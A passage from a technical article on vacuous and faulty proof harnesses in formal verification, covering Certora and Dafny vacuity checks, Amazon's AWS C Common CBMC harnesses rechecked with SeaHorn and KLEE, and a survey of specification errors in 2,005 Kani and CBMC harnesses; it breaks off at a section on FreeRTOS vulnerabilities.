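| `basic` | vacuity | no execution reaches the end of the rule | `x > 2` and `x < 1` both required |
| `basic` | trivial invariant | an invariant that holds in every state, including unreachable ones | `x * x >= 0` |
| `advanced` | assertion tautology | an assertion that is true even without the rule's conditions | `x < 2` or `x >= 2` |
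| `advanced` | assertion structure | a compound assertion that a simpler one could replace | `(x < 0) => (x >= 5)` for unsigned `x` |
| `advanced` | redundant requirement | a `require` that excludes nothing new | `x > 3`, then `x > 2` |

The `advanced` level also runs the two `basic` checks. Its assertion-structure check is close to Beer's definition of vacuity. For example, if an assertion says that `x` is at least 5 whenever `x` is negative, and `x` is unsigned, the verifier never has to prove that `x` is at least 5.

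Certora runs none of these checks unless the option is set. It advises starting with `basic`, because `advanced` also flags some correct rules. Certora's *CLI Options* recommends using the option routinely while developing rules, and when rules pass surprisingly quickly or easily.

A separate built-in rule, also called sanity, tests the setup before anyone has written a rule. It calls each function of the contract with arbitrary arguments and checks that at least one execution finishes without reverting. Certora's *Built-in Rules* explains that a function failing this test reverts on every input, which makes every rule that calls it vacuous. The most likely cause is loop unrolling, which can also leave a CBMC harness with no executions to check, even without an assume statement.

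Certora's *Checking Specifications* calls the vacuity check useful but "not a good measure of coverage", because the check passes if even one input reaches the assertions.

### Which facts a proof needed

All of these checks require additional solver queries. The verifier for Dafny, a programming language in which functions have preconditions and postconditions, gets similar information from the original query. Like CBMC, it proves an assertion P by passing the solver a formula that includes the assumptions, the program's behaviour and ¬P. If the formula has no solution, the solver can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula that has no solution on its own. The core contains the facts that this particular proof used.

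If the unsat core doesn't include the negated assertion ¬P, the other facts contradict each other and the assertion passed vacuously. If the core doesn't include an assumption, this proof didn't need it.

In a Dafny version of the function that reads a 16-entry table at an unchecked index, the assertion would be `i < 16`, so ¬P would be `i >= 16`.

| Assumptions | Core returned by the solver | Conclusion |
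|---|---|---|
| `i < 16` | `i < 16`, `i >= 16` | nothing to report |
| `i < 16`, `i < 100` | `i < 16`, `i >= 16` | `i < 100` is unnecessary |
| `i < 16`, `i > 16` | `i < 16`, `i > 16` | the assertion passed vacuously |
| `i < 16`, `i > 16` | `i < 16`, `i >= 16` | `i > 16` is unnecessary |

The last two rows show the same program with different cores. Both cores are valid and minimal, meaning that removing any fact would make the rest satisfiable, so the solver may return either. If it returns the one that contains `i >= 16`, the tool doesn't report the contradiction and gives only the misleading remark about `i > 16`. The result of an `assert(false)` check would not depend on which core the solver returns.

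Aaron Tomb and Anjali Joshi of Amazon built this analysis and describe it in *Static coverage in deductive software verification*. They attach a named true-or-false variable to each statement, so that the core comes back as a list of names that Dafny can trace to lines of source code. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

- If the proof did not use a goal, such as an assertion or a postcondition, that goal passed vacuously.
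- If the proof did not use an assumption, the assumption is unnecessary.
- If the proof did not use a statement of the program, the statement is either unreachable or free to change without affecting the verdict.

Their example of a vacuous proof involves a function `Find` with a contract but no code yet. The contract states that the function returns a position strictly between two given positions. A caller searches the list [42, 43] for 47, between positions 0 and 1, and then asserts that the number found is 45. Neither number is in the list, but Dafny proves the assertion because no position lies strictly between 0 and 1. With the analysis on, Dafny warns that it proved the assertion from contradictory assumptions. Contracts for unwritten or external code are a likely place for such mistakes, as are the function models in a CBMC harness.

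The other two gaps appear in a binary search whose only proof goal is that it stays within the array. A precondition requires the array to be sorted, but staying within bounds does not depend on that, so Dafny reports the precondition as unnecessary. The proof also doesn't use the statements that return the result, so the program would still verify if they returned any other number.

The announcement for Dafny 4.4 describes the warnings as opt-in and recommends turning them on in the project's configuration file. Unconstrained code produces no warning and appears only in a detailed log, because many projects deliberately prove only a few properties.

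### Results on four code bases

Tomb and Joshi ran the analysis on two of Amazon's cryptography libraries, a non-public project, and Dafny's standard library. Together, these projects had 22,792 proof goals. The average time per solver query rose by between 20% and 73%, depending on the project, but the median changed by only −4% to 6%. A few very hard queries account for most of the extra time.

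Tracking the facts also changes the formula slightly, which breaks some fragile proofs. Verification failed 6 times without the analysis and 28 times with it. When Tomb and Joshi randomly shuffled the formulas and repeated the runs five times, the analysis raised failures from 18 to 85 in the non-public project and from 13 to 42 in the standard library. Graders should therefore take the verdict from an ordinary run and the warnings from a second run with the analysis on. Otherwise, some correct submissions will fail only because of the check.

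The runs produced 707 warnings. Tomb and Joshi sorted all but two of them by cause:

| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| Precondition or assume statement that no proof needed | 270 |
| Assertion added to help a later proof, but not needed | 267 |
| Contradiction in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Impossible cases in proofs or specifications | 40 |
| Intentional proof by contradiction | 31 |
| `assume false` written by an engineer | 17 |
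| Run-time test of a fact already proved | 9 |
| Dead code | 2 |

About three quarters of the warnings concern unnecessary facts, which clutter a program without making its proof wrong. The most serious finding was an inconsistency in the axioms that Dafny itself adds to every formula, specifically those about newly created objects in memory. It caused 69 warnings, all in one project, and Dafny's developers have since corrected the axioms.

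The 17 cases of `assume false` came from engineers who wanted to skip a difficult proof.

An older technique, smoke testing, inserts `assert false` at many points and reports each one that the verifier can prove. Tomb and Joshi could compare it with the core analysis only on the non-public project, because the smoke-testing code failed on many of the others. Smoke testing took more than three times as much solver work and gave 2,897 warnings, compared with 78 from the core analysis. They considered 2,897 far too many for developers to sort through. The smoke-testing warnings also referred to Boogie, the intermediate language Dafny translates programs into, rather than the Dafny source.

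Tomb and Joshi say their warnings have no false positives, with two exceptions. The first is proof by contradiction, where the assumptions are meant to be contradictory, so the 31 warnings about such proofs were not useful. An engineer can silence these warnings by marking the assertion with the attribute `{:contradiction}`, but a grader would have to forbid that attribute in submitted code, or the submitter could use it to switch the check off. The second exception is an assertion that is logically unnecessary but contains an expression that prompts the solver to apply a general rule. Dafny may report this assertion as redundant even though the proof fails without it.

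### Finding the assumptions that conflict

Even when a check shows that some assumptions conflict, finding them is hard in a harness with hundreds. Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* describes a procedure for hardware, where engineers call assumptions constraints. They first remove all constraints and run the checker. Any assertion that is still vacuous is itself faulty or conflicts with the design, and they repair it before continuing. They then restore the constraints. If an assertion becomes vacuous again, they run it with each half of the constraints in turn, and keep dividing whichever half makes the assertion vacuous. With one faulty constraint among 1,000, this takes at most 15 rounds.

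The method comes from Anshul Jain of Oski Technology. Verification Academy's *Minimizing Constraints to Debug Vacuous Proofs* says it is worth the effort because most bugs that model checking misses in industrial designs can be traced to a failing cover.

Plain halving works for a single constraint that conflicts with the design, but it can miss a conflict between two assumptions. If `i < 16` is in one half and `i > 16` is in the other, both halves run without a problem. Removing assumptions one at a time is slower but handles this case. Suppose a harness assumes `i < 200`, `i < 16`, `i != 7` and `i > 16`. Removing `i < 200` leaves the contradiction in place, so that assumption stays out. Removing `i < 16` eliminates the contradiction, so it goes back in. By the same test, `i != 7` stays out and `i > 16` goes back in. After four runs, only the two conflicting assumptions remain.

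An unsatisfiable core gives a shorter list to start from. However, minimizing the core inside the solver doesn't necessarily minimize the assumptions, because the solver works with clauses, and one assumption can become many clauses. *designers work less with quality formal equivalence checking* makes this point about proofs that two circuit models behave identically. Its algorithm minimizes the set of assumptions, until removing any one of them would break the proof.

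Certora's *Coverage Info* describes an automatic analysis that finds a minimal set of commands responsible for a result and can explain why no execution reaches an assertion. Its `basic` mode is fast but may mark relevant commands as irrelevant or irrelevant ones as relevant, while `advanced` is slower and more precise.

The same analysis exposes a rule that reaches its assertion but checks nothing about the contract. The rule requires that some address `other` differs from a fund's current manager. It then calls an arbitrary function of the contract and asserts that the new manager differs from at least one of these two addresses. No address can equal two different addresses, so the assertion holds whatever the contract does. Certora marks the calls to the contract as irrelevant to the proof.

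Repairing a contradiction may leave the harness over-constrained. In an example from Cadence, a maker of chip-design tools, engineers relax a constraint on a signal `a` so that it may stay low, and the vacuity warning disappears. But the constraint still requires that whenever `a` is high, it stays high for one to five more cycles and then goes low. This applies to every cycle in which `a` is high, including the last one, when `a` would have to be both high and low in the next cycle. The checker therefore excludes every execution in which `a` ever goes high, but the vacuity check passes because the executions in which `a` stays low remain.

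### When the proof needs a false assumption

In the first row of the table-lookup example, the assumption `i < 16` causes no contradiction, and the proof needs it. The checks described so far don't examine callers, so they would not flag the assumption even if a real caller passes 200.

The repaired function tests the index itself, so either that test or the assumption is enough to prove the read safe. If the solver's core contains the test, Dafny reports the assumption as unnecessary. The unrepaired function never gets that warning, because its proof would fail without the assumption. Penalizing submissions for each warning could therefore rank the faulty function above the correct one. It makes more sense to delete the unnecessary assumption and verify again, since a function that passes without it is safe for every index.

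Like Kani's function contracts, Dafny closes part of the gap by asserting a function's precondition wherever verified code calls it. Dafny does not check calls from outside the verified program.

The analysis also gives little warning when a method has no postcondition, because the method contains no contradiction and Dafny lists its unconstrained statements only in the log. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) addresses this in AI-written Dafny code with a test that takes under 10 milliseconds. The test accepts a method only if at least one postcondition names a function or predicate from the separate specification. In an internal audit of VCG, a code-generation system, about 27% of the components that had passed Dafny failed this test. The figure was about 98% for another approach, which used Dafny as an intermediate language and did not aim to link its postconditions to a specification. These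 figures count missing references, so they do not establish that every rejected proof was vacuous. The test can also accept a meaningless postcondition, such as `Sorted(a) || true`, which names a predicate but is always true.

*Verified but Vacuous* measures one visible kind of weakness, but AI-written specifications more often fail in ways that leave the proof looking normal. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of training language models to write Dafny, sorted 115 failed specifications by cause. Only 4 were trivial, 51 did not verify, and 60 were too weak. Programs in the last group often verified on their own, and many relied on improvised preconditions, such as limits on two numeric fields. *Re:Form* found the weakness by comparing each specification with a reference known to express the intended behaviour.

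## AWS C Common: expert harnesses checked again with other tools

AWS C Common is an open-source C library of lists, strings, hash tables and similar building blocks. Other Amazon software, such as the AWS Encryption SDK, relies on it. In 2019, one full-time verification engineer and two interns at Amazon used CBMC to verify 171 of its functions in 24 weeks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the Technion later ran nearly all the team's harnesses in other tools and found mistakes in several that had been passing for years.

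### How Amazon's engineers worked

Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020) report in *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* that the work uncovered 83 issues in the library, including 57 null-pointer dereferences and 10 integer overflows. The team rated only two of the issues as high severity. The engineers wrote a patch and a proof for every issue, and the library's developers accepted all of the patches.

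The harnesses average 20 lines and follow one pattern. Shortened, the harness for a function that fetches a list element looks like this:

```c
struct aws_array_list list;     /* no initial value */
size_t index;                   /* no initial value */
/* ... allocate memory for the list and for val ... */
__CPROVER_assume(aws_array_list_is_valid(&list));
if (!aws_array_list_get_at_ptr(&list, val, index))
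  assert(list.length > index);
assert(aws_array_list_is_valid(&list));
```

The validity check, `aws_array_list_is_valid`, is an ordinary C function that returns true for a well-formed list. The harness assumes the check holds before the call and asserts that it holds afterwards, so a mistake in it changes both the inputs considered and the property checked.

Chong and colleagues warn about assumptions that are too strong. Developers and verification engineers therefore reviewed the harnesses, and each proof report included a coverage listing of the source code. The engineers also copied the preconditions into the library's functions as run-time assertions, so every test run, including those of other projects that use the library, checked whether callers met them. These checks exposed inconsistent tests in a second Amazon library, AWS C IO.

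### Making the harnesses run outside CBMC

Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year rechecking the harnesses, as reported in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021). They ported 169 harnesses to SeaHorn, another bounded model checker, and 153 to KLEE, which follows a program's paths using symbols in place of concrete inputs. They also turned 146 of the harnesses into targets for the fuzzer libFuzzer. The 2022 journal version adds another verifier, SMACK.

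CBMC treats the two variables without initial values as arbitrary, so the harness above covers every index, as Amazon's engineers intended. But standard C doesn't define what those lines mean. SeaHorn and KLEE work on the output of Clang, an ordinary compiler, which doesn't have to treat an uninitialized variable as "any value". Priya and colleagues therefore added explicit calls to `nd_size_t()`, which returns an arbitrary number, and `memhavoc`, which fills a block of memory with arbitrary bytes.

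With these calls in place, a harness is a normal program that people can compile and run. In the fuzzer's version, `nd_size_t()` returns random numbers, and an assume statement abandons the run if its condition is false. An assumption that no input can satisfy would stop every run, and the fuzzer's coverage report would show that no code after the assumption had executed.

### Errors hidden because allocation never failed

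Priya and colleagues describe seven errors. Two of them came to light when they changed how the harnesses model `malloc`.

The first is in the validity check for byte buffers. A byte buffer has a pointer to its memory, a capacity, and a length that records how much of the capacity is in use. Priya (2021), in *Bounded Model Checking of Industrial Code*, reduces the check to this:

```c
bool BB_is_ok(BB *b) {
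  return b->len == 0 || b->buf;   /* should test b->cap == 0 */
}
```

The faulty check accepts a buffer with a capacity of 64, a length of 0 and a null pointer. A function that relied on the capacity and wrote a byte would crash. Used as an assumption, the check admitted buffers that should never exist, and used as an assertion, it did not reject a function that produced one. Unit tests did not reveal the mistake because every correct buffer also passes the faulty check.

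In the first SeaHorn version, `malloc` never failed, and SeaHorn's vacuity check flagged some assertions after the call as vacuous. Priya and colleagues then allowed `malloc` to return a null pointer. One harness failed, and its counterexample led them to the validity check. Amazon's harnesses had passed because their other preconditions guaranteed that the buffer always had memory, which hid the weakness in the check. The bug report led Amazon to review all of its CBMC proofs and fix numerous other problems.

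The second error is in `assert_bytes_match`, a helper that compares two blocks of memory. The faulty part amounts to this:

```c
assert(!a == !b);   /* both null or neither; wrong when len == 0 */
```

An empty byte buffer in this library has a null pointer, but an empty C string does not, because it still contains its terminating zero. The helper's assertion was therefore too strict and rejected a pair that it should have accepted. The harnesses passed anyway because none of their executions produced the null pointer. Some of them failed once `malloc` was allowed to return null. Both errors had been in the code for at least two years.

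### Restrictions that saved solver time

The harness for checked multiplication had a wrong assertion and so few inputs that it passed anyway. The target function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns an error if the product does not fit:

```c
uint64_t a = nondet_int() ? 0 : UINT64_MAX;
uint64_t b = nondet_uint64_t();
if (!aws_mul_u64_checked(a, b, &r))
  assert(r == a * b);
else
  assert(b > 0 && a > UINT64_MAX - b);
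```

The last line of the harness should assert that a × b overflows, but it asserts that a + b overflows. According to a comment, CBMC took too long when `a` could take any value, so the engineers allowed only 0 and the largest 64-bit number. If `a` is 0, the product never overflows and the last line never runs. If `a` is the largest number, the product overflows whenever `b` is at least 2, and so does the sum. The wrong assertion therefore never fails.

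It fails if `a` and `b` are both 2³². Their product, 2⁶⁴, is barely too large, while their sum is only 2³³. SeaHorn could handle the full range of `a`, so Priya and colleagues removed the restriction and got a counterexample.

Amazon corrected the assertion by using CBMC's built-in test for multiplication overflow. But in CBMC builds of the library, `aws_mul_u64_checked` calls the same test, so the corrected harness compares the test with itself. Priya and colleagues point out that this harness checks none of the library's executable code. Their SeaHorn version analyzes an implementation that the library actually uses.

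Solver time also limited the linked-list harnesses. In the original style, one loop built a list up to a maximum length, and a second loop walked through it after the call. Priya and colleagues created only the first node and gave it an arbitrary, possibly invalid address for the next one. The function `list_front` should read only the first node, and SeaHorn would report a memory fault if it followed that address. This harness has no loops, and its result holds for lists of any length. It also catches a version of the function that removes or changes the node, which the original harness missed.

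### An assertion in an impossible branch

Only one of the seven errors is a plain vacuous pass. Priya simplifies it as follows:

```c
assume(0 <= b && b <= 10);
if (a < (b - 5) && a >= (b + 5)) {   /* && should be || */
  assert(c > 0);
}
```

No number is both below b − 5 and at least b + 5, so no execution reaches the assertion. The real harness checks `s_swap`, which swaps two entries in a priority queue. The harness's unreachable branch calls a helper that asserts that two lists are equivalent.

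SeaHorn's vacuity check, which checks that every assertion is reachable, found the error. CBMC's coverage report had also marked the call to the helper as not covered, but apparently nobody noticed, and the mistake stayed in the harness for at least two years. Priya and colleagues point out that a coverage report has no obvious threshold for passing. Amazon had not yet fixed the harness when they published.

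Run-time assertions could not have caught this error. The five at the start of `s_swap` in Debian's *priority_queue.c* test what callers pass to the function, but the error was in what the harness checked after the function ran.

SeaHorn's vacuity check can miss an unreachable assertion because SeaHorn analyzes compiled code, and the compiler may already have deleted the assertion as dead code. Priya and colleagues made the tool list dead-code deletions, but so many were unrelated to the assertions that the list was of little use.

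### A loose assumption and an incomplete function model

The harness for comparing two of the library's own strings used the validity check for ordinary C strings:

```c
__CPROVER_assume(aws_c_string_is_valid(str1));
/* should be aws_string_is_valid(str1) */
```

The C-string check requires little more than a non-null pointer. This error loosened the assumption, so it could not hide a bug by excluding inputs. The researchers noticed it because their code editor showed compiler warnings about the mismatched types.

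The next error was in a function model for deleting an entry from a hash table:

```c
void ht_del_over(HASH_TB *t) {
  /* remove entry */
  /* missing: t->entry_count--; */
}
```

The real function reduces the table's entry count by one, but the model left the count unchanged. When Priya and colleagues replaced the model with the real code, the harness for a function that loops over the table failed because the count had become negative.

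The counterexample exposed a second mistake in the harness, which filled the table's slots with arbitrary data but never required the count to match the number of occupied slots. A table could have three occupied slots and a count of 1, and deleting all three entries would take the count to −2. This mistake had not shown up under the model because the count never changed there.

### Library code that CBMC never analyzed

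Priya and colleagues write that they found no new bugs in the library, but the last item in their appendix is a flaw in library code. `aws_is_mem_zeroed` checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros, and it reads the block as 64-bit integers:

```c
const uint64_t *words = (const uint64_t *)buf;
if (words[i] != 0) return false;
```

C allows this only if the program wrote the memory as 64-bit integers. Otherwise, an optimizing compiler may move the read ahead of the writes that set the memory to zero, so the function can return false for a block that is all zeros. SeaHorn reported a violated assertion, and the researchers traced it to this function.

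CBMC could not have found the flaw with any harness, because the library substitutes a special version of the function in CBMC builds. Priya and colleagues did not know whether the flaw causes failures in production. Production code does use the check in `s_swap`, which relies on it to decide whether a queue has a second array to keep up to date.

Fuzzing has since exposed a more ordinary bug in the library. Code Intelligence, which makes a fuzzing tool, found that the URL parser could read one byte past the end of its input. The harness categories that Priya and colleagues list do not include this parser, so the proofs did not cover the code with the bug.

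### What the re-check says about expert harnesses

The people who wrote these harnesses knew CBMC well, worked with the library's developers and had reviewers. They still wrote an impossible condition, tested for the wrong kind of overflow and left a line out of a function model. Their safeguards were poorly suited to catching these mistakes, because a validity check that is too weak never fails as a run-time assertion, and the coverage report that showed a problem did not affect the verdict.

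None of the harness errors hid a bug in the library. This counts in the experts' favor, but it depended on the code already being correct. If someone had later broken the list equivalence in `s_swap`, the assertion written to catch that mistake would still have passed. It would also pass if a grader used the harness on newly generated code with the same mistake.

The seven errors found among 169 harnesses can't be treated as an error rate, because some were in helpers that many harnesses share, and Priya and colleagues say they do not know what errors remain. A survey of 24 open-source projects, covered in the next section, gives a better idea of how common such errors are.

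### When two tools disagree

Most of the errors emerged because the port changed an assumption built into the CBMC runs, such as how memory allocation behaves or which version of a function the build includes. Running the same harness through a second solver would have kept those assumptions. The extra tools were not equally productive, and Priya and colleagues report that SeaHorn found all of the violated specifications.

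A failure in a second tool can also be a false alarm. The bug report *False alarms for AWS C Common tasks* lists 40 of these harnesses on which the verifier CPAchecker wrongly reported errors. Every case the reporter examined involved external functions such as `memset`, for which CPAchecker may have lacked code. Copying harnesses can also introduce real mistakes. The correction *aws-c-common*, by tautschnig, fixes benchmark versions of the harnesses in which the assumptions that should have limited allocation sizes were missing or made no sense.

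Even the careful port to libFuzzer narrowed the inputs. For SeaHorn, the harness assumes that a buffer's length is at most its capacity. A fuzzer would waste many runs on random values that break this rule, so the libFuzzer version calculates a suitable length directly:

```c
len = (cap == 0) ? 0 : len % cap;
```

The remainder is always smaller than `cap`, so the fuzzer never tests a full buffer with a capacity above zero. It would miss code that adds one byte too many to a full buffer. The SeaHorn version includes full buffers, so running both tools covers this case.

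### Environment assumptions written as mocks

Some of the same researchers later looked for better ways to write function models. *Unlocking the Power of Environment Assumptions for Unit Proofs* (Priya, Kahsai and Gurfinkel, 2024) compares three styles of model on a message handler from Trusty, Android's secure environment for sensitive applications. A fake is a simplified working copy of the surrounding system. It takes effort to build and may itself need verification. A function summary returns new arbitrary values at each call. This was too loose for the message handler, because the length returned when it read a message could differ from the length announced just before.

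A mock stores only what the target function needs, in this case the announced length. The group's library, SeaMock, also lets an engineer specify how often the target function may call each mock and in what order. The mock for reading a message assumes that an earlier call has set the length, and SeaMock can verify this otherwise implicit assumption by checking that the call came first.

One engineer used SeaMock to write harnesses for 31 functions of mbedTLS, an encryption library, in five weeks. That is 6.2 harnesses per person per week. The rate for AWS C Common was 2.4, although Priya and colleagues caution that the two projects are hard to compare.

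Mocks can still over-constrain a harness. One of the mbedTLS mocks stands in for the function that receives data from the network:

```c
int ret = nd_int();
assume(ret <= 0 || ret >= (int)nb_bytes);
return ret;
```

If any data arrives, the mock delivers at least `nb_bytes`, a minimum that the harness sets. A real network connection can deliver data in smaller pieces, so the harness leaves out some partial deliveries whenever the minimum is above one byte.

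## Errors in the harnesses of 24 open-source projects

The AWS C Common errors came from one library and one team. In November 2026, Kolyakov and colleagues published a survey of 2,005 harnesses from 24 projects, half of which use CBMC and half Kani. They found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of the 35 still passed.

### How the survey worked

A preliminary search for seven bounded model checkers found 96 repositories that use Kani, 38 that use CBMC and ten that use ESBMC, the next most common, so the researchers kept only Kani and CBMC. A wider search found 1,602 candidate repositories. The researchers removed forks and clones, and a language model screened out tutorials and benchmarks, which left 457. From these they picked 12 per tool, favouring popular and mature projects from different fields. The selection ranges from Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor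 with almost 38,000 stars on GitHub, to merc, a model-checking toolset with four. AWS C Common contributed 173 harnesses.

People seem to have written most of the harnesses. Commit histories show signs of AI assistance in three projects, and the harnesses concerned make up 5.2% of the total. Engineers may also have used AI without recording it.

To find errors, one researcher read the harnesses of three projects by hand and began a list of the kinds of property they check. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol then worked through the other projects in batches of four. It sorted the properties into categories and reported any whose wording might differ from what the engineer meant. The researcher reviewed these reports and recorded the confirmed errors.

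The team also ran every harness with its project's own settings, normally with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. Of the 2,005 harnesses, 1,948 finished, 52 of them only with higher limits. None reported a violated property, and two failed because a loop bound was too low. So few failures are expected from harnesses in regular use. According to Delmas and colleagues, Firecracker, s2n-quic and Hifitime run theirs on every code change, so someone would soon notice a failure.

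About 97% of the faulty harnesses passed, as did about 97% of all the harnesses, so the verdict didn't help identify the faulty ones.

### How often harnesses restrict the check

| Restriction | All harnesses | CBMC | Kani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input preconditions | 1,263 (63%) | 1,039 (78.7%) | 224 (32.7%) |
| Explicit loop bounds | 1,082 (54%) | 909 (68.9%) | 173 (25.3%) |
| Function models | 625 (31.2%) | 591 (44.8%) | 34 (5.0%) |

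So restricting a check is normal, but these figures don't measure how many of the restrictions are wrong. The CBMC training chapter *Proof assumptions* defends the value of restricted proofs, as long as people remember what the proofs leave out.

Most harnesses contain little to review. The median harness has seven lines and one precondition, although one has 30 preconditions. The precondition count includes only assume statements, similar Kani calls and contract clauses. It omits early returns on unsuitable inputs, which have much the same effect as assume statements. Several harnesses in x86_64, a Rust library for programming 64-bit PC processors, return early when an arbitrary number is not a valid address.

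Loop bounds are the least worrying of the three restrictions because, unlike assume statements, they have a safeguard. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, so a bound that is too low normally makes the run fail, as it did for the two harnesses above.

About half of the 1,456 function models in the survey are contracts that each project verifies separately against the real function. Another 572 are hand-written code in the harness file. Only one project, Firecracker, has assertions that test a function model. Its replacement for the system clock returns arbitrary times, and a harness checks that a later call never returns an earlier time.

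The tools' default settings also affect what a pass covers. Every project keeps the default checks on, but no Kani project turns on any optional ones, and only two CBMC projects check for memory leaks.

### Properties that say the wrong thing

In 24 of the 35 faulty harnesses, the property itself was wrong:

| Error in the property | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| "Old" value saved as a pointer, so it changes with the new one | 8 |
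| Operators applied in an unintended order | 5 |
| Assignment (`=`) where the engineer meant a comparison (`==`) | 3 |
| Comparison with the wrong expression | 3 |
| Wrong operator in a test for permitted enumeration values | 2 |
| Check on an unchanged original instead of its modified copies | 1 |
| Wrong range for a return value | 1 |
| Condition that every Boolean return value satisfies | 1 |

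The most common error appears in mlkem-native, a library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One function copies `x` into `r` if `b` is 0 and otherwise leaves `r` alone. Its contract says, in shortened form:

```c
ensures(forall(i, 0, len,
        r[i] == (b == 0 ? x[i] : old(r)[i])))
```

Here `old(r)` means the value of `r` before the call. But `r` is a pointer, so CBMC saves the address, not the data stored there. After the call, `old(r)[i]` reads the current data at that address, which is `r[i]`. When `b` is not 0, the contract therefore compares `r[i]` with itself, and a faulty function could fill `r` with garbage and still satisfy this condition.

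An example from s2n-tls, Amazon's library for encrypted connections, depends on a rule of C that catches many programmers. The assertion should check that two bytes, `hi` and `lo`, combine into the 16-bit number at `dest`:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);     /* as written */
assert(((hi << 8) | lo) == *dest);   /* as intended */
```

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the first version compares only `lo` with the result and then combines the answer with the shifted upper byte. If `hi` is 1 and `lo` is 2, the correct result is 258. If the function returned 0 instead, the comparison would give 0 (false), but `256 | 0` is still 256, and C treats any nonzero number as true. The assertion can fail only when `hi` is 0, one of its 256 possible values.

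A cover statement would not reveal either error, because executions do reach the condition. Deliberately adding a bug that the harness should catch reveals them, because the harness doesn't catch it. For example, if the s2n-tls function is changed to drop the upper byte and return only `lo`, the comparison is always true, so the assertion passes for every input.

### The x86_64 proof that examined no address

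The other 11 faulty harnesses restrict the check wrongly. Three have contradictory or ineffective guards that leave some assertions unreachable or vacuous, much like the impossible branch in AWS C Common's `s_swap` harness. In the remaining eight, the condition that selects the inputs is wrong. The example comes from x86_64, with shortened names:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;   // A and B are different
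kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

These lines serve two proofs. One sets `panic_mode` to false and covers ordinary addresses, for which the code should return a correct result. The other sets it to true and covers boundary cases in which the code should panic (Rust's term for stopping with an error). The variable `p` is supposed to indicate which proof an address belongs to.

The first line makes `p` true if `addr` differs from A or from B. Because A and B are different, every address differs from at least one of them, so `p` is always true.

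The second line keeps only executions where `p` equals `panic_mode`. In the ordinary proof, this assumes that true equals false, so Kani discards every execution and the proof passes without checking any address.

The engineer probably meant `addr == A || addr == B`:

| Address | `p` as written | `p` with `==` | Proof it belongs in | Proof it ends up in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | expected panic | expected panic |
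| B | true | true | expected panic | expected panic |
| any other | true | false | ordinary | expected panic |

The two proofs together still cover every address, so a reviewer who checks only for missing addresses would find no gap. The expected-panic proof is also weaker, because it now accepts addresses that should not cause a panic. If it uses Kani's `should_panic` attribute, a panic at any address is enough for it to pass, even if the code no longer panics at A or B.

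A bare `kani::cover!()` after the assume statement would be reported as UNREACHABLE in the ordinary proof. In the expected-panic proof, it would be reported as SATISFIED, which would not reveal the error. The useful cover statement there checks whether the address can be neither A nor B, and the correct result is UNSATISFIABLE. A grader that requires every cover statement to be satisfied would reject the correct harness and accept the faulty one.

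Extra checks of this kind would usually take little time, since the median run in the survey took 0.62 seconds. A fast pass is a poor warning sign, because 64% of the completed runs spent less than a second on the actual analysis, although Certora suggests running its sanity checks when a rule passes surprisingly quickly.

### Why low coverage was seldom a vacuous pass

Kolyakov and colleagues also measured what share of the lines a harness could reach were covered under its assumptions, function models and loop bounds. They obtained figures for 1,781 harnesses. The median was 98%, and 45% of the harnesses covered every line. Only 124, or 7%, covered less than half. The researchers looked for the cause in each of these:

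| Cause of coverage below 50% | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Fixed inputs or settings that leave other paths unexplored | 63 |
| Unreachable functions included in CBMC's line count | 46 |
| Contracts used in place of functions, whose own calls then never run | 7 |
| Vacuous pass: execution ended before the intended assertions | 8 |

The second row is mostly a result of how the total was counted. In 41 harnesses for FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, a networking library for small devices, the total included one-line placeholders for functions that the harness had deliberately left out. Without the placeholders, all 41 are above 50%, with a median of 96%.

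The 63 harnesses with fixed inputs are harder to judge. A harness that tests one configuration covers few lines, but it still checks that configuration, which may be all its author wanted. The fixed inputs become a problem if nobody checks the other configurations, or if someone takes the pass as a result for the whole function.

So a grader that rejected every harness below 50% would reject 124 to catch eight vacuous passes. This would also be the wrong check for most of the known errors. The researchers don't say whether the eight vacuous harnesses are among the 35 faulty ones, but even if all of them are, the other 27 faulty harnesses are not vacuous.

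A harness can have high coverage and still contain either kind of error. The s2n-tls assertion runs, so its misplaced comparison doesn't lower coverage. An unreachable assertion lowers coverage only slightly. If a harness and the code it calls have 50 lines and only the assertion is never reached, coverage is 98%, which is the survey's median.

The median also describes only the code each harness can reach. Each project's harnesses together cover between 1 and 264 functions, while the projects contain between 35 and 12,570. Harnesses generally cover a much smaller share of the functions in larger projects. In one project, a payment network called xln, the harnesses cover none of the library's functions, so they prove nothing about that code.

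### What the 35 errors can't tell

Dividing 35 by 2,005 gives 1.7%, which covers only the errors that a language model reported or a researcher noticed. The share of faulty harnesses is unknown because nobody knows how many errors both missed. Kolyakov and colleagues tested whether a second, independent run of the same model would sort properties into the same categories, and the two runs agreed on 97% of 2,316 decisions. The test did not measure how many errors the review missed, and the agreement is little evidence about that because two runs of one model may overlook the same things.

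The researchers also did not choose the projects at random. The three kinds of error shown in code above account for 21 of the 35 faulty harnesses, all in four projects, so a different selection could have given a much higher or lower figure. Ten of the 12 CBMC projects are Amazon's own or part of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices that Amazon maintains, so much of the CBMC half may reflect the habits of one group of engineers.

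The review also looked for properties whose wording differs from their intended meaning, an error that a reader can often see in the harness itself. Other errors are harder to find by reading. In Priya and colleagues' work on AWS C Common, some errors appeared only after a change to the model of memory allocation. An error in an assumption such as `i < 16` in the table example is even harder to find by reading, because the assumption is written exactly as its author intended. Finding such errors takes knowledge of the callers, or a known bug that the harness should catch, which is how researchers found faults in the input models of FreeRTOS harnesses.

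## FreeRTOS harnesses tested by putting known vulnerabilities back

The most direct way to test whether a harness can catch a bug is to put a known vulnerability back into the code. Engineers undo the fix and run the existing harness unchanged. The code is now unsafe, so the checker should report a failure. If it reports success, something is wrong with the harness or the settings used to run it.

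Whoever reported a vulnerability has usually shown that the dangerous input can reach the function in real use. The person running this test can therefore judge whether an assumption such as `i < 16` is fair without studying the callers.

### Eleven vulnerabilities in FreeRTOS

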